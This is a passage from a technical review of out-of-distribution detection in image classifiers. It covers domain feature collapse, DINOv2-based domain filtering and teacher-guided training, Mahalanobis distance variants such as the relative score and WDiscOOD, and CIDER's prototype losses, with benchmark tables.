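To test the theory, the researchers collected eleven datasets that each cover a single domain, including colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, plant leaves, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as new classes from the same domain, and repeated each experiment with five random choices of held-out classes. Images from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on each dataset for 300 epochs.

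Their remedy, which they call domain filtering, adds a frozen copy of DINOv2, the general-purpose image model trained without labels. An input first has to lie close enough to the training images in DINOv2's features, with a threshold that 99% of the training images pass. An ordinary detector then examines the remaining inputs in the features of the labelled network. The table gives average FPR95 for ten of the datasets. It leaves out Rock, a set of photographs of rocks, for which the filter worked badly. (FPR95 here follows the definition in OpenOOD v1.5, so it is a share of ID inputs.)

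| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 11.8% |

Frozen DINOv2 is nearly perfect at detecting inputs from other domains but poor at detecting new classes, much like RoBERTa before fine-tuning. The filter keeps most of this ability to detect other domains, with little loss in detecting new classes. It also flagged chest X-rays as out-of-distribution relative to colon tissue images, although DINOv2 had probably not been trained on either kind of image.

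In the last row, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than nearest neighbours on other domains. This is odd, because if an input that fails the filter immediately counts as OOD, the detector that runs after the filter should hardly affect those results. The software may have combined the two stages differently from the published algorithm.

On Rock, a few unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, raised the filter's threshold so much that many out-of-distribution images passed. FPR95 with nearest neighbours was still 52.5%. Setting the threshold to pass 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered FPR95 to 27.9%, but the filter then rejected more genuine rocks.

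The filter's success is weaker evidence for the theorem than the paper suggests, because it proves that DINOv2's features distinguish domains without proving that the labelled network's features don't.

### How far do networks compress?

Both theorems assume that training finds the minimal representation. Yang et al. cite a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby for the view that this assumption generally applies to deep networks. *Domain Feature Collapse* claims only that networks always compress to some degree, and says that full compression may not occur in practice, for example in networks with far more parameters than they need. Partial compression is not enough for the theorem, because a network could discard other information, such as the exact position of an object, and keep information about the domain.

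Even partial compression is hard to establish in the literal sense. A network's features are long lists of real numbers, and two different photographs almost never produce exactly the same list. In principle, the features therefore still identify the photograph, and $I(x;z)$ is as large as it can be. A shared feature that shrinks to a millionth of its size contains as much information as before if nothing rounds it off. Detection depends on whether the feature is large enough to affect a particular score.

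Measurements of variance do show strong compression. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues, the same five researchers, studied eight of the eleven datasets. They computed the effective rank of the features,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Variance spread equally over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. On colon tissue, a network with 2,048 features and six training classes had an effective rank of just 5.2. Neural collapse would leave at most five directions with any variance, so this is close to the extreme.

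But the same kind of network could still separate domains. With colon tissue as the in-domain data, the MSP score had an average FPR95 of 53.0% on images from other domains, while the Mahalanobis score had 12.5% with the same features. *Domain Feature Collapse* presents the MSP result as a catastrophic failure. Its abstract attributes the 53.0% to handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits. The paper also warns that detectors fail on nearby domains, based on the ReAct score's FPR95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays, but plain MSP had 3.3% on the same images.

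The clearest counterexample is kidney tissue, where MSP had an FPR95 of 76.6% on other domains and the Mahalanobis score had 3.8%. At that threshold, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flags 3.8% of ID images and misses 5% of OOD images, an average error of 4.4%. By Fano's inequality, the features must contain at least 0.74 of the 1 bit needed to tell the two groups apart perfectly. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that its experiments do not measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly and that detection could fail even when this quantity is large, as it did here with MSP.

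### What carries the result over to a new domain

The training data contain only one domain, so the domain label is constant and has zero mutual information with any features, even ones that copy the whole image. The theorem avoids this triviality by referring to domain features, such as the shade of a tissue stain, which can vary a little within a domain. It implies that the network ignores the variation in these features that is present in the training data, but it doesn't establish how the network responds to values that never occurred in training.

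In the two-coordinate example, suppose that the shared coordinate $b$ is always 0 in training. Features that record only the class coordinate $s$ then carry the same information about the training data as features that record both $s$ and $b$, so the bottleneck loss is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer either. But a detector that uses only $s$ would score an input with $b = 6$ as normal, while one that uses both coordinates would score it as very unusual.

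This gap is more serious than the similar one in label blindness. A network trained on faces with six expressions can learn to ignore expressions in general, but a network trained only on colon tissue has no examples from which it could learn to ignore the difference between tissue and house numbers.

Something besides the loss must therefore remove sensitivity to new domains, and a penalty on large weights is the most concrete candidate. Yang and colleagues work through a linear case with two classes. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

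$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert_F^2\right).$$

Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises the penalty without helping to predict the class, so the optimal $A$ has no such part. A foreign input that differs from the training data only in those directions therefore gets the same features as a familiar one. This holds even for directions that never varied in training, which the bottleneck argument does not cover. Long and colleagues' result on output weights has the same basis.

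In a deep network, the penalty may take a long time to have this effect. A rough calculation from Yang and colleagues' training settings suggests that a weight with no influence on the classification loss would keep about two-thirds of its size after training on Rock, but only about 1% after training on the satellite images. Both networks trained for 300 epochs, but the satellite dataset is more than ten times larger, so each of its epochs contains many more updates.

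Training time could also explain why between 65% and 90% of the variance in the features lay within classes on Rock, Garbage and Yoga, compared with at most about 7% on the other five datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute the high values to the variety of images within each class. But those three datasets are also by far the smallest, with fewer than 2,400 training images each, while the others have at least 14,600. Training on 1,500 images of colon tissue for the same 300 epochs would help to tell the two explanations apart.

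OOD inputs do differ from ID inputs in the directions that the classifier neglects. Yang and colleagues measured the size of the features outside the main class directions and found it larger on average for OOD than for ID inputs in 38 of 40 runs. They prove that distance scores fail when OOD features are small in those directions and resemble ID features in the rest. But a small difference may be enough for the Mahalanobis score, which divides the displacement in each direction by the usual variance in that direction. Yang and colleagues object that implementations add a constant to the variances, which limits this effect. The constant can't limit it much, because over their eight datasets the Mahalanobis score averaged an FPR95 of 25.6% on other domains, compared with 35.0% for nearest neighbours and 51.3% for MSP.

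### Training with a teacher

The domain filter has to run a second network on every input. Yang and colleagues' alternative, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 only while the classifier is learning. For each training image, they take DINOv2's features $u(x)$, subtract the overall mean $\mu$, and remove the directions along which the class means differ:

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P)\,(u(x) - \mu).$$

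Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the class directions. While the classifier learns the labels, a small extra network $h$ has to predict this remainder from the classifier's features $z$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. After training, they discard DINOv2 and $h$, so the finished classifier is no slower than an ordinary one. The table gives the average FPR95 of a ResNet-50 on the eight datasets, without the teacher and then with it.

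| Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.0% → 66.7% | 51.3% → 42.2% |
| Energy | 73.9% → 67.5% | 52.7% → 41.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.3% → 68.4% | 35.0% → 22.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 70.1% → 59.1% | 25.6% → 13.9% |

Every score improved on both kinds of shift. But DINOv2 alone had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains with the Mahalanobis score, so the classifier acquired only part of its teacher's ability. Where the extra computation of running DINOv2 on every input is acceptable, the domain filter looks like the better protection against images from other domains.

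The improvement on new classes from the same domain may come from information in $u_{\text{dom}}$ that isn't specific to the domain. This remainder contains everything in DINOv2's features except the directions that separate the training classes. Some of it could distinguish a new class from the old ones, like the features that would have distinguished dogs from cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. The classifier may also have improved in general, since its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food, although it fell by four points on Yoga. Training the classifier to imitate all of DINOv2's features, including the class directions, would show how much the projection contributes.

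When the classifier was itself a copy of DINOv2, the teacher improved detection of other domains with logit-based scores but barely helped distance-based ones. FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.4% with MSP and from 47.7% to 38.9% with energy, but only from 22.3% to 21.5% with the Mahalanobis score. Yang and colleagues suggest that teacher and student were too similar for the teacher to add much. That may explain why the student learned little new, but not why the Mahalanobis score still did so much worse than with frozen DINOv2, since the extra loss should have helped preserve DINOv2's domain features. Perhaps $h$ could predict the remainder from features that had become very small. The loss would then preserve the information in the network without keeping those features large enough for a distance score to detect.

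Yang and colleagues also tried a supervised contrastive loss, which directly pulls together images of the same class but does nothing to preserve other features. It did not prevent the loss of domain features. Compared with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 worsened from 25.6% to 32.0% on other domains and from 70.1% to 80.8% on new classes. With nearest neighbours, FPR95 on new classes improved from 70.3% to 64.7%, but other domains became harder to detect.

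### A second network for redundant class features

A classifier may also neglect features that do relate to the labels. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the example of a network that recognises dogs by their heads and ignores their bodies. That network would confidently classify an unfamiliar object with a dog-like head as a dog, even if its body looked nothing like a dog's. They propose training a second network on the same labels but pushing it to use features that the first did not.

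Their theoretical argument conflicts with both theorems. They write the label information in the input as

$$I(x;y) = I(z;y) + I(x;y \mid z)$$

and conclude, because the last term can't be negative, that a classifier's features $z$ lack some of this information. But the last term can be zero. In that case $z$ is sufficient, as both theorems assume.

The dog example holds even if the features are sufficient. If the head alone identifies a dog, the body adds nothing to the classification, so a minimal representation can drop it even though it is strongly related to the label. The head and the body then each contain all of the label information, which contradicts Zhao and Cao's assumption that this information divides into a part for each network. Their method could still help, because checking the body would catch an object that resembles a dog only around the head.

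In practice, they construct the new features $c$ from the auxiliary network's output $v$ and the original features $z$ as

$$c = v - \epsilon\left(\Sigma z + (v^\top z)\,v\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original features and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The formula comes from a weighted average that gives more weight to features less like $z$. The detector averages the two networks' class probabilities and takes the highest one as its score.

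With CIFAR-10 as training data, this raised the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets from 78.7% for ordinary MSP to 81.9%. With Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it rose from 75.2% to 76.9%. The gains are modest but fairly consistent. The Mahalanobis score was still better on photographs of birds with either training set. The method can't solve domain feature collapse, because both networks learn from the class labels and neither benefits from domain features that are independent of those labels.

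### The case against supervised classifiers

Li and colleagues draw a much more general conclusion in *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (ICML 2025). They argue that a distance score only measures whether an input's features are unusual, and that a score such as MSP only measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Better scores cannot reliably solve the problem, because a classifier may never learn what separates a new class from the old ones, as with the dogs and cats.

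Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are ID. In experiments by Li and colleagues, uncertainty scores distinguished such photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which are OOD. The classifiers were at least as certain about these as about ordinary ID images.

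One remedy is to add an "other" class and fill it with examples of OOD inputs during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of extra images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, which many applications need to classify correctly.

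These results show convincingly that no fixed set of outliers prepares a classifier for everything, but they don't establish that the whole approach is misguided. A network can keep much of the information that training gives it no reason to keep, as the Mahalanobis results on kidney tissue show. Labelled classifiers also did clearly better than chance on new expressions, cars and foods, although nothing in their training required it. Features that separate known classes often separate new ones too.

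Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, up to the largest version of DINOv2, on distinguishing ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even for the largest, a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the best practical detector did worse still. Much of the remaining gap closed when they used the OOD data to choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis score. The features of large models therefore contain much information that current detectors do not use.

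## The Mahalanobis detector with and without class labels

After a network is trained, the user can still choose whether the detector measures distance to each class separately or to the training data as a whole. Early results seemed to conflict on whether this choice matters, largely because the experiments used different OOD inputs. The class means matter a great deal when the inputs belong to new classes that resemble the old ones, but a single Gaussian fitted without labels has often done about as well when the inputs come from another source.

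### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues argued for their class-conditional distance in 2018 by way of the softmax. If the features $f$ follow their Gaussian model and class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid f) \propto \exp\!\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c\right),$$

which is a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax network might follow such Gaussians. The inference is weak, since many other distributions lead to the same softmax. But the formula does help to explain why a distance can catch inputs that the classifier's confidence misses. The term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, which grows as an input moves away from all the training data, is the same for every class and drops out of the probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

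With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer's features had an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 0.899 and 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability. Lee and colleagues achieved their best result, an AUROC of 0.991 and an FPR95 of 3.6%, with two additions. They changed every pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class, which widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs, and they combined the distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation data. In a DenseNet, another type of image classifier, earlier layers often detected OOD inputs better than the last one did, perhaps because class labels shape them less.

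According to Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on samples of the test data. When Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate validation data instead, combining layers did worse than using the last layer alone, with an AUROC of 0.739 against 0.897 on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10.

### One Gaussian for all the data

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the assumption that all classes share one covariance. A softmax layer classifies largely by angle, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction. They suspected that the detector's success despite this depended little on the classes.

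To test this, they fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and measured the Mahalanobis distance to its centre, which they call the marginal Mahalanobis distance. They also split the 512 principal components of the features into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503, and computed distances using each part. The table gives the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet on SVHN, without Lee and colleagues' additions.

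| Distance | Components used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class mean | All | 0.939 |
| To the nearest class mean | First 9 | 0.881 |
| To the nearest class mean | Other 503 | 0.941 |
| To the overall mean | All | 0.939 |
| To the overall mean | Other 503 | 0.939 |
| To the overall mean, without rescaling | All | 0.893 |

A classifier trained on the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one trained on the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. The components that detected house numbers best were therefore of little use for telling the classes apart. Ordinary distance, which gives little weight to directions of small variance, also did worse.

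When Kamoi and Kobayashi restored the additions and tested six classifiers on three OOD datasets each, the AUROCs of the two distances never differed by more than 0.008. Each detector in these 18 comparisons was tuned and tested on the same OOD dataset. When detectors were tuned on one dataset and tested on another, the gap could be large in either direction. For one CIFAR-100 network, with the detector tuned on SVHN and tested on the scenes of LSUN, the AUROC was 0.434 with class means and 0.767 without them. For a CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.984 with them and 0.930 without.

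The choice of OOD data also limits the result. Kamoi and Kobayashi used SVHN, LSUN and TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, for the CIFAR classifiers, and replaced SVHN with CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifiers. Every OOD dataset came from a different source than the training data. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet from their benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images make detection trivial. If Kamoi and Kobayashi used those versions, as was common at the time, some of their detectors' success may come from the artifacts.

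CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which do share a source, give a very different result. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The single Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing, while the distance to the nearest class mean had 0.749. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROCs were 0.838 and 0.885.

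### Subtracting what the classes share

Ren and colleagues' fix combines the two distances. Let $D_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, and $D_0(x)$ the squared distance to the overall mean $\mu_0$, computed with the covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the training features. The relative Mahalanobis score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\,\big(D_c(x) - D_0(x)\big).$$

Up to constants, it is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and a background model, much like the score Ren and colleagues used for bacterial DNA in 2019.

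The subtraction removes the shared features exactly, which one can see by splitting the total covariance into a part within classes and a part between them:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\,(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top.$$

Now rescale and rotate the feature space so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction and $B$ is diagonal. Put the overall mean at zero, and write $u_j$ for the input's coordinates, $m_{cj}$ for those of the class means, and $b_j$ for the variance of the class means along direction $j$. Then

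$$D_c(x) = \sum_j (u_j - m_{cj})^2, \qquad D_0(x) = \sum_j \frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j}.$$

If all the class means coincide along direction $j$, then $b_j$ and every $m_{cj}$ are zero. Both sums contain the same term, $u_j^2$, and it cancels:

$$D_c(x) - D_0(x) = \sum_{j:\,b_j>0}\left[(u_j-m_{cj})^2 - \frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j}\right].$$

With $C$ classes, the means can differ along at most $C-1$ of these directions, so for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the relative score depends on at most nine numbers. This also explains much of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found. The class distance and the pooled distance share at least 503 of their 512 terms and can differ only along the directions that separate the classes, while house-number images stood out along the other directions.

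In the two-coordinate example, the class coordinate $s$ has means of $-3$ and $+3$, and the shared coordinate $b$ cancels. What remains is

$$(|s|-3)^2 - \frac{s^2}{10} = 0.9\,\big(|s| - 3.33\big)^2 - 1.$$

For the new class centred on 0, the subtraction lowers FPR95 from about 46% with the class distance to about 20%. This is below the 30% from using $s$ alone because the subtraction also moves the point scored as most typical from 3 to 3.33, further from the gap where the new class lies.

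Each direction shared by the classes adds little noise to the distance, but a thousand of them can hide a large signal. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes with 1,024 features, only one of which differs between the classes. The OOD inputs lay eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean along that feature, which adds about 64 to the squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. As a result, many ID inputs get a larger total than many OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.83 with the class distance and 1.00 with the relative distance.

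### Gains on near-OOD inputs

Real features behaved similarly. For the CIFAR-100 network, Ren and colleagues plotted how much each eigenvector of $\Sigma$ contributed to the class distance. Along the 120 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the CIFAR-10 images were further out on average than the CIFAR-100 images. Along the rest, both groups were about equally far out, and these directions made up much of the total distance. The subtraction reduced their contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Using only the top 76 eigenvectors gave 0.797, but Ren and colleagues chose this cutoff by testing every possible one on the OOD data. The useful signal was thus in the high-variance directions, whereas for house numbers it had been in the low-variance ones.

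The table compares the two scores on near-OOD tasks, in AUROC. ViT is a vision transformer, a type of image network.

| Task | Network | Class distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA of unknown bacteria | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT, not fine-tuned | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC150 user requests | BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 |
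| CLINC150 user requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The gain of almost 16 points on bacteria depends on when training stops. The class distance peaked at 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while accuracy on the known bacteria kept rising. The relative distance is less than three points above that peak. With a BERT model fine-tuned on DNA, the class distance peaked early at 0.775, above the relative distance's final 0.720. Finding these peaks requires OOD data, however, and the relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. Since the two scores differ only by $D_0$, the class directions must have remained useful while the pooled distance increasingly counteracted them.

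On CLINC150, using the class labels in the detector raised AUROC to 0.920 even before fine-tuning, when the labels had not yet shaped BERT's features. Those features therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise new requests, and the labels helped to find the directions that hold it. Fine-tuning on the labels added about six more points and made the subtraction unnecessary.

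Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the disruptive shared features. Shrinking them would not be enough, because the Mahalanobis distance rescales them. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning tightens the clusters relative to the gaps between them, so noise from the shared directions no longer hides a new class in a gap.

### The cost of the subtraction

A shift that affects only shared directions cancels as well. In the two-coordinate example, inputs with the $s$ of a familiar class and a $b$ around 6 almost never pass the class distance, but 95% of them pass the relative one. (In real features, a shared feature that varies together with a class-specific one can still influence the score.)

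*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) clarifies the assumption behind this by studying a mixture model that always reserves some probability for an unseen class and draws that class's mean from the same Gaussian as the known means. If there are many examples per class and the classes are far apart relative to their size, the odds that an input belongs to a known class depend almost entirely on its relative Mahalanobis score. The score therefore measures how much better an input fits a known class than a new class of the same general kind. An input of an altogether different kind fits both badly, but its score depends only on the difference between the two fits.

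In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the relative distance did better than the class distance on far-OOD inputs too. The table gives AUROC for the class distance, then for the relative distance.

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.842 → 0.898 | 0.897 → 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.587 → 0.802 | 0.694 → 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.619 → 0.826 | 0.747 → 0.881 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.554 → 0.770 | 0.743 → 0.864 |

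These far-OOD datasets also contain new classes, which can stand out along the class directions. The drawback is easier to see in a comparison with ViM, a detector that combines the logits with the size of the features outside the main directions of the training data. On the full ImageNet, the relative distance scored higher than ViM on near-OOD inputs (0.770 against 0.721) and lower on far-OOD inputs (0.864 against 0.927). The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 and the smaller ImageNet set, but on CIFAR-100 the relative distance scored slightly higher on both near- and far-OOD inputs.

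The advantage over the class distance also depends on the network. Linderman and colleagues tested a vision transformer on the full ImageNet benchmark and found hardly any difference on far-OOD inputs (an AUROC of 0.926 for both distances) and a small one on near-OOD inputs (0.790 against 0.800). The number of features may be part of the reason. The transformer has 768 features, and a thousand class means can differ along all of them, so perhaps no direction cancels exactly. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so more than half of the directions must cancel.

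A better test of this drawback would change the source of the data but not the classes. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) makes such changes artificially to recordings of brain activity. The class distance beat other detectors based on the classifier when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled the channels or changed the reference electrode. This fits the idea that shared directions reveal a change in recording conditions, though the detectors differ in other ways too. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, however, it would be better for a detector to ignore such a change.

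Both distances can also fail on inputs that no person would confuse with the training data. *In or Out?* (2023) introduces NINCO, a set of 5,879 images checked by hand to contain no object from the ImageNet classes, along with 17 simple synthetic tests such as plain black or grey images. On NINCO, the relative distance performed well with every model. On the synthetic tests, the class distance, the relative distance and ViM each failed several of them on at least 21 of 26 models, where failing a test meant accepting more than 10% of its images. The subtraction in the relative distance can't be the whole cause, since the class distance failed too. Müller and Hein (2025) offer a likelier explanation in *Mahalanobis++*, which is that images with little variation tend to produce short feature vectors, and in many models short vectors get small distances.

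### One cluster or many

Detectors can also use clusters that do not match the classes. In *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR images with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning, and SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels. For each network, they computed distances to the class means, to a single overall mean, and to the means of clusters that an algorithm found without labels.

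Both kinds of training with labels produced well-separated classes. When the clustering algorithm divided the supervised contrastive features of CIFAR-10 into ten clusters, about 90% of the images in a cluster belonged to the same class, so detection was almost the same with these clusters as with the real classes. The classes overlapped in SimCLR's features, and detection with those features was usually best with a single cluster and the Mahalanobis distance.

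This only loosely supports matching the detector to the training. SimCLR with a single cluster did very well when CIFAR-10 was the training data and CIFAR-100 was the OOD data, even though these are near-OOD inputs. With the datasets swapped, the best combination was ordinary cross-entropy training and cosine similarity to the class means. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner or even a solid trend.

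Their version of the Mahalanobis distance may exaggerate the advantage of a single cluster, because it gives each cluster its own covariance matrix instead of a shared one. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate the spread of 2,048 features in every direction. Adding clusters therefore makes the covariance estimates worse while describing the data in finer detail. Linderman and colleagues saw a similar problem on ImageNet, where near-OOD AUROC was 0.793 with a shared covariance matrix and 0.707 with a full matrix for each class. Repeating the comparison across cluster counts with a shared matrix would separate the two effects.

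The largest cluster was almost 2.5 times as wide as the smallest, but giving each cluster its own threshold usually worked slightly worse than using one threshold for all of them.

### Scoring the two subspaces separately

WDiscOOD, published in 2023, keeps the shared directions but scores them separately. Chen and colleagues first rescale the features so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction. With $g(x)$ for the part of the features that separates the classes, $h(x)$ for the rest, $\nu_c$ for the class means in the first subspace and $\nu_0$ for the overall mean in the second, the score is

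$$S(x) = -\min_c \lVert g(x)-\nu_c\rVert \;-\; \alpha\,\lVert h(x)-\nu_0\rVert.$$

If the second subspace contains no differences between class means, the squares of the two lengths add up to Lee and colleagues' distance. The relative distance drops the second part, while WDiscOOD weights it by $\alpha$, which the user chooses.

Over six OOD datasets for ImageNet, the combined score was only slightly better than the class distance. With a ResNet-50, average AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.872 and FPR95 fell from 53.2% to 49.9%. With a vision transformer, average AUROC rose from 0.943 to 0.944 and FPR95 fell from 27.2% to 26.4%. The shared directions alone had AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.937, nearly as good as the whole distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found much the same on smaller images.

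By FPR95, the class directions worked better on iNaturalist and two collections of scenes, SUN and Places, while the shared directions worked better on Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a classifier confidently mistakes them for familiar classes, so the class directions were bound to do poorly on it. The other datasets can't be cleanly separated into those with new classes and those from new sources.

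The trained weights seem to matter more than any of these refinements. On iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, the class distance averaged an AUROC of 0.928 with Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 0.743 with Zhang and colleagues'. The energy score did better with Zhang and colleagues' network, averaging 0.895 compared with 0.506. The architecture and the OOD datasets were essentially the same, so the two networks had probably been trained differently.

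### Variants that later benchmarks favour

The variants that do best in later benchmarks all use class means. The relative distance did better than the original one in Zhang and colleagues' results and, for most models, in *In or Out?*, although the best single detector in *In or Out?* was the original distance with a pretrained vision transformer. Müller and Hein compared 44 ImageNet models and found that the original distance did better than the relative one once they had rescaled every feature vector to length one. *MahaVar* (2026) also uses how much an input's distances to the different class means vary.

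## Two ways of tightening clusters in training, with opposite results

Developers can tighten class clusters directly by adding a term to the training loss. CIDER, a method Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, pulls each class together and pushes the classes apart, and it made OOD images much easier to detect. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added centre loss, which only pulls each class together, and reported slightly worse detection. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ray's effect is small and measured against a single run without centre loss, and CIDER's advantage disappears for some new classes that resemble the training data.

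### CIDER's two losses

CIDER rescales every feature vector to length one, so the features lie on a sphere and only their directions matter. Each class has a prototype $\mu_c$, a unit vector that follows the average direction of the class's features. With $c(i)$ for the class of input $i$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the compactness loss is

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top \mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau)},$$

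which is ordinary cross-entropy with prototypes in place of the last layer's weights. The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j/\tau).$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$.

The name "compactness loss" is slightly misleading, because the loss's denominator also pushes an input away from the other classes' prototypes. This push fades once the classes are far enough apart to classify. With two classes and an input exactly on its own prototype, moving the prototypes from 60° to 90° apart lowers the compactness loss by less than 0.007 but lowers the dispersion loss from 5 to 0. The dispersion loss therefore keeps pushing the classes apart long after further separation has stopped helping classification.

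Averaging over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so CIDER updates a prototype with each new input from its class:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z}{\lVert \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z \rVert}.$$

Ming and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Each training step performs the update before computing the losses, so the dispersion loss can presumably affect the network through the newest features.

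### Results on CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on house numbers (SVHN), textures and three scene datasets (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). Their main baseline was SupCon, which compares images with one another instead of with prototypes. The table shows averages over the five OOD datasets.

| Training | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | MSP | 83.1% | 0.753 |
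| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 0.795 |
| Cross-entropy | Energy | 70.7% | 0.826 |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 67.2% | 0.859 |
| SupCon | Nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 0.861 |
| CIDER | Nearest neighbours | 46.9% | 0.877 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, CIDER's FPR95 was lower still, at 44.4%.

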